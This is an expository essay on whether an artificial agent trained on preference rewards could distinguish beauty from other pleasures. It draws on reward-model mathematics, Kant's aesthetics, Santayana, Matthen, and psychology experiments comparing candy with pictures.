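# Criteria by which an artificial agent could tell beauty from other pleasures

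## Why a reward for pleasure does not pick out beauty

Beauty is a quality that people find in things that please them when they look, listen or think, such as a landscape, a face, a piece of music or a mathematical proof. Aesthetics, the branch of philosophy that studies beauty, has long linked it to pleasure. This link has always been problematic because people also enjoy many things they would never call beautiful, such as a hot bath or a pay rise. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant separated the beautiful from the agreeable, his name for what merely pleases the senses, and philosophers still argue about where to draw the line.

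The problem also arises in engineering. Many artificial agents, including chatbots and image generators, learn by trying to increase a numerical reward, which often represents how much people like the result. Because of how engineers produce this reward, it is not enough to teach an agent to tell beautiful things from merely pleasant ones, or to make beautiful things itself.

### Rewards, reward models and preference data

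Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it receives over time. The reward function is the rule that sets the number for each outcome. In chess, it might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, stresses that this feedback grades the behaviour without showing what the learner should have done instead. A chess program that loses gets −1 and has to find the bad move by itself. In the same way, an agent that gets 0.8 for a picture learns that the picture did well, but not whether the score was due to the composition or to the pretty face in the middle.

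A programmer can write a reward function for chess, but nobody knows how to write one for a good picture or a tactful reply, so engineers usually learn it from people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for language models. Engineers first train a model to follow requests. Then they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives". A proxy is a measurable substitute for what is actually wanted, as exam marks are for understanding. An agent that optimizes a proxy hard enough can raise its score without improving what the proxy was meant to measure.

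The reward is learned from preference data, which are records of which of two or more items people chose or ranked higher. A typical record contains a prompt, the response someone preferred, and the response they rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these records as ground truth. People judge under instructions, within a culture and often under time pressure, and reasonable people may disagree.

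The instructions given to raters matter because people may answer "Which do you prefer?" differently from "Which is more beautiful?" *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a paper on how AI-generated text gets its value, compares a "Beauty" frame, meant to draw out judgements of form and style, with a "Personal Use" frame, meant to draw out judgements of usefulness. Most preference data don't make this distinction, because the people who collected them wanted to know which output raters liked.

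### A candy and a sonata with the same score

Most reward models turn choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It was used early on in food tasting. *Pork Tasting Data*, the documentation for a data set from their paper, describes two judges choosing between pairs of pork samples. The pigs had eaten corn alone, corn with a peanut supplement, or corn with a large peanut supplement, and each judge made each comparison five times.

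Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, recommended paired comparison to food scientists because a judge only has to consider two items at a time and say which is better. Rating items on a scale had worked less well. He quoted a complaint that such a scale is often a "rubber yardstick", because the gap between two samples' scores shrank when a better third sample was presented with them.

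The formula gives each item a positive strength *p*. The chance that a judge prefers *a* to *b* is *a*'s share of the combined strength:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b}$$

It is usual to write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score *r* can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_a}$ then gives

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

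The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if *a* leads by 1, and about 88% if *a* leads by 2.

Suppose that, out of a hundred people deciding how to spend the next five minutes, 73 would choose a candy over a plain cracker, and 73 would choose a movement from a piano sonata over the cracker. If the cracker's score is set at 0, the candy and the sonata both score about 1, and the formula predicts an even split between them. Adding 10 to all three scores changes none of the predictions, so even the 1 does not measure an amount of anything. Sun and Shen (2024) go further in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, arguing that for their purposes a reward model only needs to get the ranking right, so any transformation of the true reward that keeps the order will do.

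If people split evenly between the sonata and the candy, more training will push the two scores together. Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. With an even split and equal scores, the average penalty is 0.693. If the model scores the sonata higher by 1, perhaps because it is beautiful, the penalty is 0.313 for each person who chose the sonata and 1.313 for each who chose the candy, an average of 0.813. Training therefore discourages the distinction, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the evidence for equal scores.

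Different preferences can also produce the same score. A hundred people who can hardly decide between sweets and Beethoven will split evenly, and so will a group of fifty devoted to sweets and fifty devoted to Beethoven. If the raters compare candies only with candies and sonatas only with sonatas, the data constrain the scores even less. Adding any constant to every sonata's score would not change any prediction about the data, so whether the best candy outranks the worst sonata would depend on how the network happened to generalise.

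*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this reduction of every quality to one number "scalar collapse" and lists it among the formula's limitations. One remedy it mentions is a model with several outputs, such as separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. An engineer could add an output for beauty, but whoever picks the examples to train it would need a way to decide which pleasant things count as beautiful.

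### Predicting, applying and having

"Telling beauty from other pleasures" can refer to at least three tasks, and a system might do any one and fail at the others.

The most modest goal is to predict what people call beautiful. This requires a set of labels, a clear statement of whose labels they are, and a test on items new to the system. The only standard is agreement with those people. If most of them call a wedding cake beautiful, the system is right to predict that, even if a philosopher would disagree. How the system makes its predictions doesn't matter, so pleasantness may be a good enough proxy, provided the pleasant items and the beautiful items in the test are mostly the same.

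To apply the concept of beauty correctly to new cases, an agent needs more than accurate prediction. It needs a statement of what distinguishes beauty from other pleasures, and examples in which one is present without the other. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) illustrates how a system could predict well and still misapply the concept. The study correlated beauty scores with the intensity of various emotions across a set of images, for human raters and for AI. The patterns were similar for joy, satisfaction, disgust and disappointment, but diverged for craving. People tended to keep bodily desire separate from aesthetic appreciation, and the study suggests that AI may fail to do so. Such an error could easily go unnoticed in an average accuracy figure over a broad set of images.

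These two tasks can differ even if beauty is simply whatever people call beautiful. People change their verdicts after a second hearing, or when they realise that they were hungry or in love with a portrait's sitter. A considered judgement can therefore differ from a quick click, and preference data mostly record the click.

The last job is to have an internal state that plays the role beauty plays in people. Accuracy doesn't matter for this job, since a creature might have such a state and respond to things that move no human. The job requires a description of what causes the state and how it then affects attention, memory and action. It also requires evidence about the system's workings, because a system could produce the right words without any such state.

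This view of minds is called functionalism. As Thomas (2025) explains in *Qualia Optimization*, it holds that a state counts as pain or desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of, so a computer could in principle be in the same state as a brain. Thomas adds that functionalism alone does not settle whether any feeling accompanies that role. To conclude that it does, one must also assume something else, such as that felt experience depends on states of this kind.

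A study can examine a system's internals without testing whether the system feels anything. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) asks what it means for a machine to recognise beauty, and looks for the answer in how neural networks represent images. Rusnak reports that networks trained on different data represent aesthetic images more similarly than unaesthetic ones. This finding concerns the structure of representations and would hold even if no network has ever felt anything.

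### Reward is not felt pleasure

An agent that gets a high reward at a sunset does not necessarily enjoy it. Inferring enjoyment from the reward assumes that reward is the machine's version of pleasure. Introductions to reinforcement learning encourage this assumption by likening reward to pleasure and pain, but Barto wrote more carefully that evaluative feedback "need not involve pleasure or pain".

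Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, supply a formal reason for caution. Multiply every reward by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, and the learning problem does not change in any way that matters to the agent. Say an agent gets 1 for each moment in front of a sunset and 0 for each moment in front of a wall. Subtract 5 throughout, so that the sunset yields −4 and the wall −5. The agent will seek out sunsets exactly as before. If the number were an amount of pleasure, the first agent would be having a fine time and the second would be in unbroken misery, with nothing in their conduct to show it. (This holds for an agent that goes on acting indefinitely. Where an agent can end the task early, a penalty at every step gives it a reason to stop.)

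Daswani and Leike propose to measure an agent's happiness by how much better things turn out than it expected, or $r + \gamma V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}$. Here *r* is the reward just received, $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ are the agent's estimates of future reward before and after receiving it, and γ is a discount on the future. By this measure, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Daswani and Leike set aside whether the agent experiences anything, and they equate pleasure with reward by stipulation, so their paper is not evidence that reward feels good.

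Even in animals that plainly feel pleasure, the signal that drives learning is not the same as the pleasure. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that in trained animals the brain chemical dopamine surges at the cue that predicts a reward, whereas the main pleasure comes from consuming it. The brain regions for learning and for liking are not identical either.

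*Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) collects several proposals for what better evidence might look like. They include a "liking" component that determines how good an experience is, separate from a "wanting" component that changes behaviour, and an architecture in which pain and pleasure occupy short-term memory. Each candidate is an arrangement of parts that a reward number alone does not reveal. Thomas, who wants to improve the experiences of AI agents, has to assume that they have any, and says he does so to explore what would follow.

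None of this prevents a program from predicting labels or applying the concept of beauty, since it could judge correctly whether each sunset is beautiful without feeling anything.

### Criteria written in advance and criteria learned from examples

A designer can write a criterion before seeing any ratings, such as a rule that counts the symmetries in an image. Anyone can read the rule, apply it to an object nobody has judged, and trace its mistakes to a particular line. But the designer has to know what to write. A learned criterion does not require this, so engineers use reward models for goals they cannot specify. A reward model learns whatever distinguishes the examples people favoured from the ones they passed over.

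A network trained on examples learns whatever distinguishes the beautiful ones from the others. If every beautiful example in the data is also the more pleasant one, a network that has learned only pleasantness will fit the data perfectly, and training will not correct it. To prevent this, the data should include contrast pairs, which are two stimuli matched in pleasantness of which people judge only one beautiful. Somebody must find those pairs, word the question and choose the raters, so a learned criterion always depends on a written one. Choosing between a learned and a written criterion therefore means deciding how much to write down and how much to leave to the examples.

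### Six test cases

Any criterion, written or learned, should have to face some awkward cases. These six will serve throughout.

- Sucking a candy tests whether a criterion can tell beauty from a plain pleasure of the senses.
- Relief when pain stops tests whether it can handle a strong pleasure that comes from the end of something bad, with hardly any object to contemplate.
- An attractive face tests whether it can separate the pleasure of looking from desire for the person, in a case where everyday speech uses the word "beautiful" for both.
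- A short proof, such as the ancient argument that there are infinitely many prime numbers, tests whether it can reach beyond sights and sounds to ideas.
- A sunset tests whether it can deal with something that has no maker and that most people have seen many times before.
- Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, an anguished figure under a blood-red sky, tests what it does with a work that many people value and few would call pleasant.

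## What sets the beautiful apart from the agreeable in philosophy

The best-known attempt to separate beauty from other pleasures is Kant's *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment*, the first half of his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). It describes several marks that judgements of beauty have and other judgements of liking lack. Kant did not think these marks added up to a rule for picking out beautiful things, and he considered the search for such a rule a waste of effort. But each mark describes something about how people judge, so an engineer can try to turn it into a test and see what the test leaves out.

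### Three kinds of pleasure

Agreeable things, such as a sweet wine, leave people wanting more of the same. Good things please people who have a concept of what those things should be or do. A knife is good because it cuts well, and a kind act is good in itself. A dish can be agreeable without being good, as when someone enjoys a spicy stew he knows he will regret. Beautiful things need not satisfy an appetite or meet a standard. Kant gives the examples of flowers and leafy ornamental patterns, which please people even though they signify nothing.

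He also held that animals feel the agreeable and any rational being can recognise the good, but beauty exists only for beings that have both an animal nature and reason. Presumably, a program without a body could predict what people call beautiful but could not find anything beautiful.

### Kant's four marks

Kant's first mark of the beautiful is disinterestedness. By "interest" he meant the pleasure people take in a thing's existence. Suppose someone asks a man whether a palace is beautiful. He may answer that he prefers restaurants, that vain aristocrats wasted poor people's labour on it, or that he would be content with a hut on a desert island. Kant grants all of this but points out that the man hasn't answered the question, which was whether he enjoys contemplating the palace, however little he cares that it exists.

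A judgment of beauty also claims everyone's agreement. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction "agreeable to you". Kant thought it would be ridiculous to call a building "beautiful for me", because to call it beautiful is to expect the same pleasure of everyone. Yet the speaker cannot prove that the building is beautiful by applying a concept, as he could prove that a table is square. Frank Sibley later defended a similar view of words like "graceful".

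The third mark is purposiveness without a purpose. A beautiful thing looks as if someone had arranged it for an end, but the person admiring it has no end in mind. A botanist knows that a flower is a plant's reproductive organ but ignores this when he enjoys its shape. People judge a church or a horse, however, partly by what such a thing should be. Kant called this dependent beauty and did not count judgements of it as pure.

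The last mark is necessity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains as an "ought" in the sense that the speaker holds that everyone should share the pleasure, whether or not they will. Kant called this necessity exemplary because the judgement serves as an example of a rule that nobody can state.

### The free play of imagination and understanding

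It is odd that a private feeling should entitle anyone to make demands of other people, and Kant's explanation starts from ordinary perception. Imagination, in his sense, combines sensory data into a whole, and understanding supplies the concepts. When someone sees a green square, the concepts *green* and *square* govern how imagination combines the data, and the process ends there. With a beautiful object, the parts fit together as though some concept governed them, but no particular concept does. Imagination and understanding keep stimulating each other, and the person feels this as pleasure. Some commentators compare it to relating the shapes in an abstract painting to one another and finding an order that has no name.

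Bluehm (2018), in *Commentary*, corrects psychologists who had described free play as an interaction between sensation and understanding. Free play requires imagination, which works on what it receives, while sensation only receives. A burst of sweetness on the tongue therefore provides very little material for free play.

Kant also insisted that the judging comes before the pleasure and produces it. If the pleasure came first, it would be merely agreeable. Scholars still dispute how to read this passage, but on any reading, an agent that receives a reward and then labels its cause "beautiful" reverses this order.

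Free play is supposed to justify the demand for agreement because nobody can perceive anything unless imagination and understanding cooperate. If one person can insist that others see a green square as green, he can also expect them to share the cooperation that makes such seeing possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the most serious objection as a dilemma. If all perception involves free play, everything is beautiful. If only some does, free play requires something more than ordinary perception, and the fact that everyone can perceive a green square does not show that everyone ought to have the extra experience.

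Most defenders accept that free play is special. Henry Allison, for example, argues that Kant only had to show that demands for agreement can be legitimate in general, not that any particular one is. Theodore Gracyk instead reads Kant as allowing that every object can be found beautiful. Neither reply helps an engineer much, because a program that looked for successful cooperation between perception and concepts would respond to every object it recognised, and Kant mostly used metaphors to describe what makes free play special.

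### Taking possession out of the picture

A test for disinterestedness could compare how much an agent values a thing when it may do as it likes with it and when it may only attend to it:

$$D = \frac{V_{\text{attend only}}}{V_{\text{unrestricted}}}$$

*D* should be close to 1 for a sunset, since nobody can own one, and slightly above 0 for a banknote, since a little of the pleasure comes from its engraving.

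Candy shows a flaw in this test. Nobody can taste candy without putting it in their mouth, so a ban on consuming it is also a ban on perceiving it, and *D* comes out at 0 for a reason unrelated to beauty. A fairer version would let the taster spit the candy out, or would offer it after a large meal. Kant similarly remarked that hungry people relish anything edible, so only the well-fed can show whether they have taste. But many well-fed people enjoy candy, so it would pass this version, although Kant would still call it agreeable because the pleasure lies in the sensation and makes people want more.

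Kant also requires that pleasure in the beautiful create no desire for the object. An agent that learns from reward cannot fully meet this condition, because it tends to seek again whatever rewarded it. People behave similarly, and some will cross a continent to see a painting. In *The Pleasure of Art*, the philosopher Matthen asks whether wanting to visit an exhibition counts as desiring the works in it. He concludes that "desire for the object" means little until we specify what the person wants to do with the object. A workable test would have to permit the desire to keep looking and exclude other desires, but Kant does not list the desires to exclude.

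Another version of the test replaces the object with a perfect copy, which should not bother a person who is indifferent to the object's existence. Kant discussed a similar case. He observed that a nightingale's song loses its charm when a human being imitates it exactly, and suspected that listeners had confused their sympathy for a cheerful little creature with the beauty of its song.

### Liking and wanting

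Kent Berridge and his colleagues make a distinction in psychology that looks similar, between "liking", the pleasure a thing gives, and "wanting", how strongly it motivates behaviour. Dayan explains in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that researchers usually judge an animal's liking for food by the movements of its face and mouth. Opioids alter liking, while wanting depends on dopamine. The two can occur separately, as when people with an addiction crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

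It is tempting to define disinterested pleasure as liking without wanting, but Dayan's own theory suggests why this would be a mistake. He argues that liking is an early guess at what a thing will turn out to be worth. An animal's gut takes a long time to establish whether food was nourishing, and in the meantime a sweet taste provides a hint. His equation for the signal that drives learning is

$$\delta = r + [\phi(s') - \phi(s)] + V(s') - V(s)$$

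Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after a step, *r* is the actual reward, *V* is the learned estimate of future reward, and φ is the hint. When the animal tastes sweetness, φ rises from 0 to 1, which gives immediate credit for taking the bite. After digestion, φ drops back to 0, which takes 1 away. Nourishing food brings a reward of 1 that offsets this loss, but an empty sweetener brings no reward, so later learning cancels the credit. Because the changes in φ add up to zero, the hint speeds up learning without changing what the animal ends up valuing.

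On this theory, sweetness gives pleasure in anticipation of nourishment. Someone who enjoys a candy without craving another feels liking with hardly any wanting, yet his pleasure still serves a bodily need. A collector who badly wants to own a painting may also find it beautiful. The psychologists' distinction concerns how strongly a thing attracts someone, whereas Kant asked what the pleasure is based on. Dayan applies a version of his argument to aesthetic value too. If he is right, even a sunset gives pleasure in anticipation of some later benefit, and disinterestedness can only describe what the viewer wants at the time.

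### Predicting agreement and demanding it

A reward model can forecast that 80 out of 100 raters will call a picture beautiful, but Kant's second mark of the beautiful is a demand that others agree, which is different from a forecast that they will. Almost everyone likes sugar, but few people think that someone who dislikes it is making a mistake. A listener may call a string quartet beautiful while expecting nine people in ten to hate it. Kant noted that people often agree about the agreeable and often reject one another's claims about beauty.

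An experimenter could test whether the agent demands agreement by telling it that fewer people agree than it predicted. Suppose it has called the quartet beautiful and predicted 60% agreement, and it then learns that only 20% of listeners agree. A pure forecaster would only change its number to 20%. An agent that judges in Kant's sense would also correct its forecast, but it would keep its verdict, ask whether the others listened properly, and perhaps listen again. If the news had been about wine, the same agent would have accepted the disagreement. The test is whether the agent responds differently to dissent about the quartet and dissent about the wine when its forecasts for both are the same.

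This reproduces the behaviour of demanding agreement, but not the right to demand it. A programmer could make a chatbot insist that everyone ought to find sausage rolls beautiful, but that would not give the chatbot any more right to say so. Even if the whole world came to love the quartet, this would only vindicate anyone who had predicted it, not show that people *ought* to love it. Ordinary preference training makes the problem worse, because only a departure from the raters' choices counts as an error in a reward model, so there is no way to record that the raters were wrong.

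One compromise is to forecast what people would say if they were not hungry, hurried or hoping to own the thing. Kant's "ought" has a similar condition. The demand that others agree is justified only if the speaker has set his private interests aside, and Kant thought that speakers are often mistaken about whether they have. David Hume's ideal judges are a more elaborate version of this idea. But a forecast does not explain why the verdict of well-placed people should bind the rest. Kant's explanation was that all human beings share the same mental capacities. An agent that perceives differently cannot use that explanation for its own pleasures, though it could still report how the argument applies to people.

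According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant counted "this rose is beautiful" as a judgement of taste, but not "roses are beautiful", which generalises from many such judgements. A network that gives a new rose a high score because it resembles a thousand highly rated roses is generalising in the same way. This is fine for predicting labels, but for Kant a judgement of taste requires the judge to feel pleasure in the rose in front of him.

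Necessity hardly provides a separate test, because an agent would show it through the same treatment of dissent. It adds only the requirement that the judge offer an example of a rule he cannot state. Neural networks meet this requirement trivially, because nobody can read a rule off their weights.

### Hiding what a thing is for

To test for purposiveness without a purpose, an experimenter can have the agent rate an object with and without information about its function, and check whether the rating changes. A seashell's rating should stay the same, but a building's may fall when the agent learns that it is a church and not a summer house. Kant thought many quarrels about taste arose because one person was judging an object's shape and the other was judging how well it suits its purpose.

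A heap of gravel would also pass the test, since its rating does not depend on a function. The test checks only for the absence of a purpose and leaves out the appearance of organisation, which is the harder half of the mark. Regularity cannot substitute for that appearance, because Kant denied that circles and squares are beautiful simply for being regular. William Marsden, a traveller in Sumatra, had tired of the wild scenery and was delighted to find a pepper garden planted in straight rows. Kant replied that Marsden should have tried spending a day there. Once the mind has grasped the garden's pattern, it has nothing left to do, while the jungle keeps it busy. An agent could test this by looking at both for a long time.

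### Santayana: pleasure as a quality of the thing

In 1896, George Santayana defined beauty as pleasure that people experience as a quality of a thing. The pleasure of a landscape seems to belong to the hills, while a hot bath draws attention to the skin. He did not accept disinterestedness as the defining mark of beauty, because in one sense all pleasure is disinterested. A person enjoying a hot bath, for example, is not after anything further.

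According to Santayana, any human capacity can supply the pleasure of beauty, although sight, hearing, memory and imagination do so more readily than touch, taste and smell. He was willing to say that everything is beautiful to some degree, because everything can hold our attention and charm us a little, but he thought some things were vastly more beautiful than others.

An experimenter could test for this by presenting the same object while the agent is hungry, full, busy or idle, and checking whether the agent's valuation of it changes with the agent's condition. Candy loses much of its appeal after a big meal, but a sunset does not. Yet deliciousness seems to be in the candy, just as loveliness seems to be in a face. Santayana could answer that taste draws attention to the tongue, but that answer relies on introspection, which is hard to check in a machine.

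A worse problem is that a typical reward model has no input for the rater's hunger or mood, so by design it treats liking as a property of the item. If that were enough to identify beauty, everything the model scored highly would count as beautiful, including the candy. Santayana was describing how a pleasure feels to the person who has it, but the test checks only where a program stores a number.

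### Matthen: pleasure that keeps attention going

Matthen begins by distinguishing two pleasures that people usually treat as one. Relief comes when a costly state such as pain or exertion ends, and it fades as the body returns to normal. People can seek relief, but it does not help them do anything. A facilitating pleasure occurs during an activity and keeps it going. When a thirsty person drinks cool water, the pleasure keeps him drinking, and his throat and muscles work together smoothly. Once he has had enough, the water tastes the same but the pleasure disappears, and he has to force down the next glass.

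Matthen defines aesthetic pleasure as a facilitating pleasure in contemplating an object, where contemplating includes looking, listening and thinking. The pleasure is a consciously felt positive evaluation that arises directly from contemplation, a difficult and demanding activity. It also activates learned habits that motivate, ease and improve that activity. Kant had observed that people linger over beautiful things because contemplating them sustains itself, and Matthen builds a theory around this observation.

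Viewers learn these habits by trial and error. When an object interests a viewer, he can look at it in different ways, some more rewarding than others. René Magritte painted a pipe above the words "Ceci n'est pas une pipe" ("This is not a pipe"). A viewer who realises that the words are true, because he is looking at a picture of a pipe, enjoys the painting more and may start to question other pictures in the same way. Matthen compares the process to operant conditioning, in which rewards strengthen behaviour. It also resembles reinforcement learning, with ways of attending as the actions.

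This gives Matthen a version of disinterestedness that allows other motives. A student may analyse a Beethoven sonata for an exam, and a father may watch *Hamlet* because his daughter is playing Ophelia. Both can still be moved by the work, but a test that disqualified everyone with an ulterior motive would exclude both of them. His own contrasting example is a duke who surveys his fields and enjoys calculating what they are worth. The duke's pleasure is not aesthetic, because it does not rest on how the fields look or lead him to explore them further.

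An engineer could test whether the pleasure makes an agent stay with an object, whether it changes how the agent examines the object, and whether what the agent learns increases its pleasure in other objects. These tests leave out the conscious feeling. Attention also uses up a person's limited time and energy, whereas a program's designer decides what its attention uses up, so the amount is arbitrary.

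The main problem with Matthen's criterion is that it is too wide for an agent that has to pick out beautiful things in particular. A good crossword would meet it, because the puzzle is difficult and rewards better ways of thinking about it, and those skills carry over to the next crossword. This need not bother Matthen, who wants to define aesthetic pleasure and denies that art must aim at beauty. One of his examples is *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art.

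### The six cases

These are the verdicts that the marks most naturally give. Necessity has no column because it goes with the claim on agreement.

| Case | Disinterested? | Claims agreement? | Purposive without a purpose? | Pleasure seems to be in the object? | Pleasure sustains attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sucking a candy | No | No | No | Weakly | Only when savoured |
| Relief from pain | No | No | No | No | No |
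| Attractive face | Partly | Often | Only as dependent beauty | Yes | Partly |
| Short proof | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Nearly |
| Sunset | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Usually |
| *The Scream* | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Doubtful | Yes |

Relief is easy to tell apart from beauty, but the pleasure of candy is harder. Matthen allows that food can come close to giving aesthetic pleasure when the enjoyment encourages savouring more than eating. In an experiment that Bluehm discusses, 37% of participants answered "definitely yes" when asked about beauty while sucking a candy, and most of them mentioned a personal meaning such as a childhood memory. Bluehm suggests that the taste brought back the memory, in which case they may have been responding to more than the sweetness.

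Faces raise the most familiar objection to Kant, that people readily call someone they desire "beautiful". Matthen thinks that sexual attractiveness may even be the word's primary meaning in many cultures. Bluehm replies on Kant's behalf that one can desire a person and also take a reflective interest in that person's appearance. Matthen adds that sexual looking keeps the eyes on a face, but the pleasure depends on desire and prepares the body for sex, so it does not simply reinforce looking. He thinks the philosopher Jerrold Levinson goes too far in denying that human beauty can be separated from sexual attractiveness. These replies show that "beautiful" has a narrower sense that excludes desire, but not that ordinary speakers use it, so anyone collecting labels for faces has to tell the raters which sense to apply.

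The opposite objection is that many disinterested pleasures, such as enjoying a joke, have nothing to do with beauty. Kant himself said that a fire in the hearth and a rippling brook are not beautiful, although they charm us by keeping the imagination in free play. So neither disinterestedness nor a playful imagination is enough, and Kant has to rely on the form of the object. A sunset is hard to count as beautiful on this view, because it has no firm outline and consists largely of colour, which Kant usually treated as charm. Yet a sunset is about as clear a case of beauty as most people could name, so the demand for form looks doubtful.

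The proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The argument has a purpose and works entirely through concepts, and Kant called satisfaction in a solved problem approval, distinguishing it from free play. The claim that everyone should agree is also ambiguous here, because everyone ought to accept a valid proof whether or not it is beautiful. An experimenter could avoid this ambiguity by comparing the proof with a clumsy but equally valid proof of the same theorem. Matthen calls the pleasure people take in proofs "nearly aesthetic", because mathematicians find some proofs beautiful and others ugly but study them mainly to gain knowledge.

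*The Scream* is a hard case for anyone who defines beauty through pleasure. Santayana held that a work can be beautiful despite the evil it expresses, so he could look for the pleasure in Munch's lines and colours. Kant had a separate category, the sublime, for pleasure that comes only after a check to our vital powers, but he associated it with boundless things rather than scenes like a figure on a bridge. Matthen has the least difficulty because he does not equate aesthetic pleasure with fun or with looking at pretty things. His test would count *The Scream* as a source of aesthetic pleasure but, as with the crossword, leave open whether it is beautiful.

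## What experiments show about beauty and other pleasures

Kant, Santayana and Matthen made claims about what people experience when they find something beautiful, and psychologists can check such claims by asking people. An engineer would learn most from an experiment that compared two equally strong pleasures, only one of which was beautiful, because any other difference between them might serve as a criterion. The best-known experiments only come close to this design.

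### Rating a candy and a picture

In *Beauty requires thought*, Brielmann and Pelli (2017) tested two claims they took from Kant: that beauty requires thought, and that sensory pleasures cannot be beautiful. According to Medical News Bulletin, participants chose pictures from the internet that they found "movingly beautiful", and the researchers added beautiful and plain pictures from a standard collection. For the sensory pleasures, participants ate a candy or touched a teddy bear. Medical News Today reports that there were 62 participants.

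Participants rated their pleasure continuously. *Beauty at a glance* (Brielmann, Vale and Pelli, 2017) describes the method for a related experiment with 21 people. Each person rested two fingers on a tablet and spread them further apart the more pleasure they felt. An app measured the spread once a second and converted it to a number from 1 to 10. The rating went on for 90 seconds, long after the picture had vanished or the person had spat out the candy. The experimenters then asked whether the person had got a feeling of beauty from the object, with four answers from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They made the two scales so different to discourage people from giving the same rating twice.

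In that experiment, pleasure followed the same course whether people were looking at a beautiful picture or sucking a candy. It rose within a few seconds, stayed level, and faded over a minute or so after the stimulus ended. Only the height of the plateau varied. Higher plateaus went with more beauty (a correlation of 0.60), but the height was almost the same whether the stimulus lasted one second or thirty. An agent that recorded only the strength of a pleasure from moment to moment therefore could not tell pictures from candy. The small effect of duration also counts against the idea that seeing beauty takes a long look, although someone who glimpses a picture can go on thinking about it afterwards.

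In *Beauty requires thought*, 37% of participants found sucking a candy definitely beautiful. From this, Brielmann and Pelli concluded that Kant was wrong about the senses and that strong pleasure is always beautiful, whatever its source. Bluehm attributed the same answers to memories that the taste brought back. An experimenter could decide between these explanations by comparing candies that people enjoy equally but that bring back memories for only some of them. If only the strength of pleasure matters, people should say "beautiful" equally often with or without the memories.

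In his commentary *Beauty Requires Thought*, Luoto (2017) argues that looking at a picture is as much a pleasure of the senses as tasting a candy, so there is no reason to class them separately. Both pleasures do begin with a sense organ. But Kant distinguished pleasures by what they are based on, and a person can enjoy how a picture's parts are arranged, which is hard to do with a candy.

The 37% also depends on how people understood the question. Brielmann and Pelli deliberately did not define "beautiful", because any reasonable definition would mention pleasure and might prompt people to make their two ratings agree. Participants could therefore use the word loosely, as people do when they praise a beautiful sandwich. *Brain's geometries for movements and beauty judgments*, a recent paper on the neuroscience of beauty, argues that pleasure cannot be enough for beauty because people call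 tastes and smells "good" rather than "beautiful". A sizeable minority in the candy experiment did not follow that rule. A system that only has to predict what people call beautiful should learn this looser usage, but if a system has to apply the concept, someone must decide whether to accept that usage.

### Does beauty need thought?

Brielmann and Pelli tested whether beauty requires thought by distracting participants with a 2-back task, in which a person follows a series of items, such as letters, and signals whenever the current one matches the one two places earlier. The task occupies working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. According to the paper's summary, reprinted by Neuroscience News, the distraction greatly reduced the pleasure and beauty that people got from things they otherwise enjoyed a lot, but had no such effect on weaker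 pleasures.

"Requires" is too strong a word for this result. Luoto points out that 55% of participants in one of the experiments still called their own chosen pictures "definitely beautiful" while distracted. That doesn't prove that people can experience beauty without thought either, because someone doing a 2-back task still has some attention to spare. The figures fit the more modest claim, which Luoto accepts, that thought makes beauty stronger.

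He also cites evidence that people can judge whether a face is attractive after seeing it for a tenth of a second, and that these judgements closely match those they make at leisure. Even babies of two or three months look longer at attractive faces. Bluehm suggests that Luoto and his opponents are using the same name for two different things, a quick attraction rooted in instinct and a slower interest in how something looks. If so, raters who have a fraction of a second to judge a portrait will mostly label attraction.

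The experiment also compared strong pleasures with weak ones, which is a more serious problem for anyone seeking a criterion. A memory task can reduce the pleasure of a favourite painting more than that of a plain picture simply because the plain picture gives hardly any pleasure to begin with. To show that thought matters to beauty in particular, the task would have to reduce the pleasure of a beautiful picture more than that of an equally enjoyable massage.

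Later experiments with memory tasks have had mixed results. Weigand and Jacobsen (2021), in *Beauty and the busy mind*, report that a busy working memory impairs aesthetic experiences in everyday life. Engel and Rolke, in *The Role of Working Memory on Aesthetic Judgments*, describe two experiments in which people rated pictures of chairs while holding other things in memory. Ratings fell as the memory task got harder. Engel and Rolke chose chairs as neutral objects, so this result does not fit well with the claim that distraction doesn't affect weaker pleasures. They cite Bara, Binney and Ramsey (2023), in *Investigating the role of working memory resources across aesthetic and non-aesthetic judgements*, as evidence that memory load has no effect on aesthetic judgements. Engel and Rolke think the type of memory task may explain the disagreement.

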